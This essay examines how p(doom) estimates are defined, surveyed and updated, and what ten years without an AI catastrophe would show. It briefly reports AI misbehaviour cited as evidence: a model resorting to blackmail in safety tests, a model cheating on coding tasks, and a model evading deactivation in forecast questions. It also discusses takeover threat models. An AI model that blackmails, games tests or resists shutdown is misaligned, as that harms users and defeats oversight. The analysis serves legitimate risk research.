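# Whether ten years can test p(doom), and which milestones should change it

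## What p(doom) claims and why feedback on it is slow

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Researchers, policymakers and company executives use it to express their level of worry as one number. Their estimates differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, at effectively zero.

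A p(doom) figure is a degree of belief. There are no past cases of advanced AI destroying civilizations from which to calculate a frequency, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method of calculation. Each estimate rests on one person's judgement of when powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align with human intentions and how well governments will cope. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% is about as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Evidence can still bear on such a belief, and two people can still disagree about it if they have the same event and date in mind, though often they don't.

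### The event and the date

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential-risk work gave, for publication, their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The organizers had invited people who already work on these dangers, so the result describes that community, not expert opinion at large. Because the question didn't specify a cause, each answer also includes the chance of extinction or disempowerment from events such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which makes it an upper bound on that person's p(doom).

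"Disempowerment" is open to interpretation. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment, so long as considered human preferences still had a major influence on it.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies expert and amateur forecasting, has used much tighter definitions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports on a project that brought together 22 people in the spring of 2023. Half were sceptics, most of them superforecasters (generalists with top records on short-term questions in forecasting tournaments), and half were domain experts concerned about AI. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100. Collapse meant that either world output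 stayed below $1 trillion a year, roughly a hundredth of its 2022 level, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. At the end of the project, the median forecast was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group.

In its 2022 forecasting tournament, FRI instead defined the event as AI causing extinction or cutting the world population below 5,000. Hadshar reports that the medians for 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among domain experts. A fall to 100,000 people with no recovery would count as a catastrophe only under the 2023 definition, while a fall to 4,000 followed by recovery would count only under the 2022 one. Neither definition covers a world in which billions of people live on, perhaps comfortably, under AI systems they can never remove, which is a large part of what the summit's respondents had in mind.

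Different people gave these medians, so we can't assume that wording explains the whole difference. Rosenberg and colleagues allow a better comparison because they also asked the same participants how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's was 32%, only 1.6 times theirs. The sceptics seem to think mass death is much easier to bring about than extinction or permanent collapse. The gap between the groups is still large on this question, so they disagree about much more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

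Surveys of AI researchers ask about yet another event. The research group AI Impacts has asked thousands of them how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business news site, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. A change in who replied could explain some of the doubling in the median, since only about 10% of the invited researchers responded in the later round. AI Impacts also thinks the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies.

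Differing dates and conditions make p(doom) figures as hard to compare as differing definitions do. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) give two other figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said approximately 50%, without giving a date in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These three figures can't be ranked, partly because Irving's might cover this decade or the next two centuries. Williams's is conditional, and if he thinks there is an even chance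 that governments or companies will step in, his overall probability for the three years could be as low as 35%.

Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit because the answer can depend heavily on the format of the question. In a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), people who answered in odds, such as "one in a million", gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. When a reader raised this result in the discussion under FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected a weaker effect among the tournament's own participants but had no measurement of how much weaker. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director concedes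 that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A gap between 0.1% and 0.01% may therefore reflect little difference in what two people believe. Question format is a much less plausible explanation for a gap between 0.1% and 20%, at least among people who have spent weeks on the question.

### How evidence moves a probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

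**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Here the hypotheses are that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and that it won't.

Suppose, as an invented example, that some alarming AI incident has a 60% chance of occurring in the next ten years if the catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3. If the incident occurs, a person at 10% moves from odds of 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25%. A person at 0.1% moves from 1:999 to 3:999, or about 0.3%. Both have updated correctly with the same likelihood ratio, yet the gap between them has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 25. Shared evidence may therefore not bring people's estimates together quickly, even when they agree on the likelihood ratio, and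 in practice they will usually dispute that too.

No evidence can change a probability estimate that starts at exactly zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters in the 2022 tournament had put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly 0. They may have meant "too small to bother with", but if their answers are taken literally, no evidence could raise their estimates.

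Most people find likelihood ratios hard to state directly, so researchers tend to ask for conditional forecasts instead. A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives now to one event, assuming another happens. For each of their main short-term questions, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely it was to resolve "yes" by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if it did. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave a median probability of 2% for an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

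Conditional forecasts have to fit together with the number a person holds today. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the person expects to hold later, each weighted by its chance of coming about. Rosenberg and colleagues give a worked case. Someone at 25% considers a question with a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would take the estimate down to 6.2% and a "no" would take it up to 29.7%. The average is

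0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%,

so the forecasts are consistent. The reason for the rule is simple enough. Anyone who expects, on balance, to be more worried in ten years already has grounds for being more worried now, and should raise today's number until the expected rises and falls cancel out. "I'm at 5%, but once AI gets better I'm sure I'll be at 20%" is not a coherent position if AI getting better is what the speaker expects.

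The rule applies to a fixed question, meaning the same event by the same date. It averages over every future, including those in which the catastrophe has already happened and the right probability is 100%, whether or not anyone is alive to make that estimate. We can therefore consistently expect the average estimate among people who are still alive to be somewhat lower than today's.

The rule is surprisingly restrictive for someone with a very low estimate. Suppose a person is at 0.1% and gives probability q to being at 1% or above at some later time. Those futures contribute at least q × 1% to the average future estimate, which must equal 0.1%. The other futures cannot contribute a negative amount, so q can be no more than 10%. Even that maximum requires the estimate to fall to zero in all the other futures. A sceptic at 0.1% who sees a fair chance of later moving to 1% therefore needs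 to raise the current estimate or lower the probability of that move.

The sceptics in FRI's study were well within this limit. One of the short-term questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that they said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. By the averaging rule, their estimate should fall only slightly without such a finding, from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

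Higher estimates have more room to change. The same arithmetic, applied to the probability of *no* catastrophe, allows someone at 25% to assign up to a 76% chance to someday being at 1% or below. A concerned forecaster can coherently think good news is more likely than not, as long as bad news would raise their estimate by correspondingly more than good news would lower it.

### Why the answer comes late

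By comparison, a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow finds out by the next evening whether it rained. One day shows almost nothing about her skill, but after several years she has made thousands of forecasts, and anyone can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days she gave a 30% chance. If it rained on 50% of them, she knows those forecasts were too low and can raise them.

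P(doom) refers to a single event. In FRI's 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 99.88% probability of reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe, and the median concerned forecaster gave 80%. If no catastrophe occurs by then, the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour will be only about 1.25. Two weather forecasters who gave those same probabilities of a dry day could be tested daily, and after 30 dry days the ratio would be nearly 800. If a catastrophe does occur, the ratio will favour the concerned forecaster by about 167 to 1, but there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. Under FRI's definition of collapse, a few people might survive, but the question would take a million years to resolve.

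Long time horizons are a separate obstacle. Most of these estimates run to 2100 or have no date. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most earlier evidence on human forecasting concerns geopolitical questions with horizons of up to two years; in one large comparison that included superforecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody yet knows how far accuracy declines over many decades. FRI's 2022 tournament tried to avoid the delay by rewarding people for predicting what the other forecasters would say about dates after 2030. This produces an immediate score, but it measures how well people know their fellow forecasters, and whether that predicts accuracy about the distant future is uncertain. Hadshar writes that "we won't know for many decades" which of the forecasts themselves were more accurate.

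Unusually, most of what Hubinger's estimate covers falls within ten years. A ten-year test of an estimate that runs to 2100 has to rely on less direct evidence. Anyone running that test needs to decide beforehand how much the estimate should fall if the decade passes without a catastrophe, and which events short of a catastrophe would be more informative than its absence.

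## Writing the expectation down so that ten years can count for or against it

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at "20% by 2100" has not committed to anything about the next ten years. To test the estimate between October 2026 and October 2036, they have to specify in advance which event counts as a catastrophe, what the end date is, whether the number assumes that someone builds powerful AI, and how the 20 percentage points are spread across the years.

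The event needs a rule that a stranger could use in 2036 to decide whether it has happened. *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* says that most real-world forecasts don't meet this standard because forecasters are vague about both what they are predicting and how sure they are. Numerical thresholds like FRI's help, but nobody will be able to observe in 2036 that humanity will *never* recover. The ten-year version has to describe something visible, such as the world population falling below a stated figure, or AI systems still running a country's armed forces after its government has tried to shut them down. The holder can then give a separate probability that this state would be permanent.

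The estimate can keep its original date of 2100, but it also needs a second date at the end of the ten-year window and a statement of whether the catastrophe must begin or finish by then. For example, companies might deploy the fatal systems in 2035 and the deaths might come in 2040.

The forecast should also state its condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The paper defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date, if AGI does arrive, was 2050. Someone who accepts the 80% and gives a 25% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives has an overall estimate of 20%, assuming no danger without AGI. If AGI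 has not arrived by 2036, the 25% will remain almost untested. Assumptions about policy or the pace of progress should be stated too, as in the institute's separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

The last thing to write down is how the probability is spread over the years. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both say "20% by 2100". Ana puts 5 of her 20 percentage points before October 2036 and 15 after it, while Ben puts 15 before and 5 after. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, Ana's estimate for the rest of the century should fall to about 16%, and Ben's to about 6%. The decade tests Ben's forecast much more than Ana's. Ana could fairly say that things went roughly as she expected. Ben wouldn't be refuted, since he gave an uneventful decade an 85% chance, but he would have to give up most of his worry.

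If Ben doesn't write down how he splits his risk between the next ten years and later, he can claim afterward that he held Ana's view all along. There is little reason to spread the 20 points evenly over the rest of the century, which would put only about 2.7 of them in the window, because the risk depends on when dangerous systems exist. Someone with a median AGI date of 2050 will probably have a split closer to Ana's. The absence of catastrophe is a weak test for people like Ana, so they need to say what else they expect to see by 2036.

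### The charge that nothing could count against doom

Some critics think that believers in doom can't or won't write down expectations that ten years could test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs trained with anything like current methods will develop alien preferences and, once powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The critics have a stake in the matter because they have their own AI company, Mechanize, and published the essay on its website. The essay opens by noting that people accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

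They want a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for the superintelligence itself as proof, which would be unreasonable.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems. Their online appendix lists six kinds of incident, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say these incidents are what one would expect if AIs had alien drives, and fit poorly with the idea that making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all very human, so the incidents are better evidence of human drives than of alien ones.

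Both sides could be partly right, because they are comparing the theory with different rivals. The incidents may well be several times more likely under "alien drives" than under "niceness is easy", but no more likely than under "human drives". If each side had written down beforehand how probable it thought such incidents were, it would be harder for either to claim them as evidence afterwards.

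Friendly behaviour causes a similar dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its motives, since its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett et al. compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. One could explain away any good behaviour this way, so the warning is fair, but the analogy leaves out the training. We trust the coworker largely because we have long experience of coworkers and cookies, and because nobody selected this one for seeming harmless. Friendly talk that training would produce under either hypothesis has a likelihood ratio near 1.

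The essay's charge of unfalsifiability is also hard to reconcile with another of its claims. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, even though the theory would most naturally predict such discoveries. If so, the theory does make a prediction about current systems, and that prediction has done badly. Their better complaint is that the theory's defenders never said in advance which observations they would accept as evidence against it.

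A more general version of the argument is that any model good enough to support high confidence in doom should also predict something about the years before it. An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where telescopes will find it next month, and someone who forecasts a million infections by June normally has a figure for April.

The usual reply is that a theory can predict an endpoint without predicting the path. A chess player facing a top engine can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can predict the minute. Such knowledge is possible, but in these examples it is based on watching engines win thousands of games and measuring half-lives using enormous numbers of atoms. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so confidence about where it would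 lead has to come from theoretical argument. One reader of the essay's forum copy objected that Barnett and colleagues shouldn't insist on empirical evidence alone. A sound theoretical argument could indeed justify a high estimate, but it would still leave outsiders with little to check.

If the doom hypothesis and its rival predict the same events until the end, those events have a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't raise or lower the estimate. Someone who gives this reply therefore can't consistently cite blackmail in safety tests as evidence for doom.

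A theory that AI will turn out fine is just as untested as a theory of doom if both predict the same intermediate events, so the fact that doom is hard to test is not evidence that it is unlikely.

The claim that humanity gets only "one try" is the most promising one to test. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill us, and those ideas then have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough to. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as a large corporation can. Developers would find problems and patch them, as they have done from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Their forecast is about observable events, so a decade in which patches increasingly failed as systems grew stronger should count heavily against it.

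A decade of successful patching would count less against the other side. Suppose such a decade has an 80% chance of happening if Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is true and a 95% chance if the rival theory is true. Someone who was 95% confident in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would then drop only to about 94%. Believers could reasonably defend the 80% figure, but they should state it now.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

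The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who elsewhere argue for treating AI as a normal technology, think governments should not act on forecasts of existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that a unique event can have a probability and do not object to forecasting existential risk as an academic activity.

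Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that AI extinction has no reference class, a set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate. Insurers have one for car accidents. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives an older example from 1662, when John Graunt worked out from London's parish records that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could redo his sums. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

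Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events are useful to policymakers alongside scenario planning and qualitative predictions. Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers create accountability because others can track who predicts AI progress well. It's also hard for a government to avoid judging a risk, since doing nothing treats the risk as either small or beyond its control. I think these arguments justify using rough estimates, but they give no reason to trust a precise one.

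A good theory can substitute for a reference class. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause human extinction, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would wreck global agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and governance. A reader commenting on their essay adds that an asteroid estimate can leave out human countermeasures, but AI has no natural "no mitigation" baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Forecasters can partly address this by stating the policy they assume, but they would still lack a theory.

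That leaves judgement, on which forecasters disagree widely. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or lower, and a quarter gave figures too low to distinguish from zero on the graph. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but their written reasons contained few quantitative models and a lot of speculation that anyone might offer. Their disagreement is strong evidence that at least some of them are badly wrong, but a policymaker can't tell from it which ones, so it doesn't justify settling on a low number either.

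#### Can a track record help?

We can normally judge forecasters by their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that this fails for rare events. Forecaster F knows and reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that F will outscore G, we would need around a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, we would need about a trillion. The two forecasters differ on only 1 event in 100, and only slightly there, so luck on the other events outweighs the difference.

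These numbers are so large largely because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Exaggeration of this size is therefore detectable in principle, contrary to the essay's claim. But a forecaster with a good record on rare bank failures or earthquakes might not be good at forecasting AI extinction, and that problem is much harder to fix.

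#### Bias, stakes and legitimacy

The essay also gives reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting, and within the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. These reasons are plausible, although superforecasters, one of the groups supposedly biased upwards, gave the low numbers in the tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimation too, but set them aside because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. Where the burden of proof lies is not evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

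One of their proposed biases seems mistaken to me. They say that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0 to something that then happens. But as they explain in a footnote, the score rewards reporting the mean. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the mean is about 5%, which is her probability of the event and not an inflated estimate.

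Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about multiplying an unreliable probability by an enormous loss. If we treat extinction as bad enough, even a minuscule chance of it outweighs everything else, much as in Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* offers the best answer to this worry. It calls for precaution and urgent research if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we develop technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. A 1% chance is large enough to take seriously without assuming an infinite loss. But the argument still depends on a rough estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anybody can tell 1% from 0.01%.

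Their last argument is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It therefore owes an explanation to, say, the companies it would stop from releasing open AI models, and "Forecasters said 10%" is a poor one. This seems right as far as it goes, but another reader pointed out that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. The essay goes on to claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and it's hard to see how anyone could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader reasonably asks for policies that would also help if it is high.

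A ten-year test is still possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects. They warn that a milestone's wording can make it meaningless. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance in graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

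### Reporting belief and plausibility

A single probability also does not show how much its holder thinks they know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two further quantities. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

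Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might go by the sides you have seen and say 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

For AI risk, Lohn would have experts divide 100% between certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Two people who both say "25%" can then look very different:

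| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Mostly ignorant | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The probability here is the evidence for catastrophe as a share of all the evidence, leaving out ignorance. This is only a convention, and if we split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead, the second person's probability would be almost 50%.

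Recording ignorance separately could be useful over ten years. Suppose someone starts with 2% of their belief for doom, 6% against and 92% assigned to ignorance, and ends with 20%, 60% and 20%. Their probability of doom, calculated by leaving out ignorance, is 25% both times, so it doesn't reflect what they learned. But the plausibility of doom, which is the belief for it plus ignorance, has fallen from 94% to 40%.

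The method has trouble combining experts' beliefs. Lohn gives the example of one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the standard rule gives a combined belief of 32%. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, it gives about 4%. Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can produce strange and varied results, that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". He recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. That seems the right use of the idea here, since a ten-year test still needs a probability to update.

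### When the question and the report don't match

Careful people can get the wording wrong even when they intend to score the forecasts. FRI set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) of 339 experts to collect "precise, falsifiable forecasts" (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Narayanan co-wrote the paper. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. FRI then announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

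The experts had not given that probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the actual question, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. That is a forecast of a vote share. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is

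0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%,

more than double her probability. "Best match" causes a separate problem, because a panelist can pick the rapid scenario as the closest of the three without thinking that the world fits its description.

In November 2025, FRI corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't show what the experts believed about progress itself, and some of them may have misread the question and given a probability for the scenario instead.

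FRI's indirect wording is sensible because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. A forecaster writing down a ten-year expectation can get both a direct estimate and a forecast that can be scored by recording her own probability of the event and, separately, her forecast of how the named judges will rule. She should also draft the sentence she would publish in 2036 for each possible answer, and check that each sentence follows from the question she wrote.

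## Working out what ten years without a catastrophe would show

If October 2036 arrives without a catastrophe, a forecaster can begin with subtraction. The probability she had placed on a catastrophe inside the window has to go, and she measures the rest against the futures that are still possible. If p is her original estimate and w is the part of it that fell inside the window, her new estimate is

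**(p − w) ÷ (1 − w)**

Ana put 5 of her 20 percentage points in the ten-year window, so after ten years without a catastrophe her estimate is 15/95, or 15.8%. Ben put 15 of his 20 there, so his is 5/85, or 5.9%. Dividing by the remaining probability makes a bigger difference for pessimists. Someone who starts at 90%, with 60 points in the window, has 30 points left out of a remaining 40, so their new estimate is 75%.

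Bayes' rule gives the same answers. If a catastrophe is coming by 2100, Ana sees a 15 in 20 chance that it comes after the window. If none is coming, the decade is certain to pass without one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.75, which takes her odds of catastrophe from 20:80 to 15:80. Ben's ratio is 0.25. The ratio is always the share of the risk that the forecaster expected after the window, whatever the total, so a sceptic at 0.12% who spreads the risk over time as Ana does should come down to 0.09%.

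Ana can't tell from this revision whether the original 20% was right. A surgeon may think a patient has a 4% chance of dying after an operation, with most of the risk in the first week. If the patient survives that week, the surgeon will give a lower figure, but this doesn't show that 4% was too high.

### Comparing one forecast with another

We can judge whether an estimate was too high only by comparing it with another. Ana gave an uneventful decade a 95% chance and Ben gave it 85%, so the decade is evidence for Ana's estimate over Ben's by a ratio of about 1.12. Someone who had trusted them equally should now be 53% confident in Ana's estimate.

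Someone who sees no risk at all was certain that the decade would pass safely, and so does slightly better than Ana. The likelihood ratio for her 5% risk against zero risk is 0.95. Suppose the two of them could repeat those forecasts decade after decade. The evidence against a 5% risk would reach 20 to 1, a common threshold for strong evidence, after 59 uneventful decades. Larger claims fail sooner:

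| Claimed risk per decade | Chance of an uneventful decade | Uneventful decades needed for 20 to 1 against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 15% | 85% | 19 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 95% | 5% | 1 |

Survival alone can therefore discredit only someone who was nearly sure of doom within the window. Ten years without a catastrophe would barely count against Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade if he meant something close to 10%. Williams's reported 70% within three years is easier to test. If those years pass with no catastrophe, no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, the ratio against his figure will be more than 3 to 1. The summit attendees surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25% by 2100 but no earlier date, so nobody can say how much surviving the decade should change their estimate.

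### How little an event-free record can prove

We can also assess the ten years without relying on the forecasters' claims. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the same every year, r. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then (1 − r)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 26%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the decade therefore rules out only yearly risks above about 26%. This limit is very weak, since a yearly risk of 26% would make a catastrophe within the decade 95% likely. Lowering the limit to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

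The 95% means that if the yearly risk were above 26%, a decade without a catastrophe would happen less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the yearly risk has a 95% chance of being below 26%.

Engineers have the same problem with software that must almost never fail. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm by testing that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy of such a system would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000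 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a reliable estimate.

AI companies run large numbers of copies of their models, so ten years of use provides more evidence about failures that one copy can cause in everyday use. It adds much less evidence about a catastrophe that requires many copies to act together or an opportunity that rarely comes up. Copies of the same model also share the same flaws, so they don't count as independent tests.

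Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement would also take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as the programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the airliner standard once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

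Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows down so much. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. This weakens the hope, discussed above, that AI developers can patch their way to safety. A decade of successful patches would be good evidence that developers can deal with common failures, but a catastrophe would probably come from a rare one.

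#### Where the confidence comes from

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian analysis, which makes the observer's starting belief explicit. For an observer who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate, the chance of surviving a further time t, after surviving for a time T, is

T ÷ (T + t).

After ten years without a failure, such an observer would give only a 50% chance of another ten. Almost everyone is more confident than that about humanity's prospects, so they must be relying on something besides the ten years.

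Their formula can also represent prior confidence. In its simplest version, the prior works like a number of failure-free years the observer has already seen. Someone whose prior is equivalent to 190 such years gives the next decade a 190/200 chance of passing safely, which is a 5% risk. After surviving it, she has the equivalent of 200 years and gives the following decade a 200/210 chance, so her estimate of the risk per decade falls from 5% to 4.8%. Unlike Ana's subtraction, this change reflects something learned about the underlying rate, but it is tiny.

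A company's record with earlier products is similarly limited as evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we began with no opinion about how often it works, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that had released ten generations of AI models without disaster could then claim an 11 in 12 chance of avoiding disaster with the next one. Even that is generous, because the formula assumes that all the releases are alike, and each new generation of AI is meant to do things the last one couldn't.

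Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can give a very low risk estimate, but the estimate is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 tries would all fail together once in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together much more often than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. AI systems that check each other's work may well share blind spots in the same way.

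Most p(doom) figures are far larger than one in a billion, so some remain testable despite these results. But survival can't confirm the sceptics' figures. A risk of 0.12% by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.0016% a year. Establishing a risk that low with 95% confidence from an uneventful record alone would take around 185,000 years. The sceptics may still be right, but their confidence has to come from their reasons for thinking that AI is safe or controllable, and people should judge it by those reasons.

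### Exposure

Ten years without a catastrophe can test a forecast of one only if there was exposure, meaning time when AI systems able to cause the catastrophe existed and were in use. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that engineers had no way to predict failures in one setting from tests in another. We would learn little about AIs strong enough to try to overpower people from ten years of experience with AIs too weak to do it.

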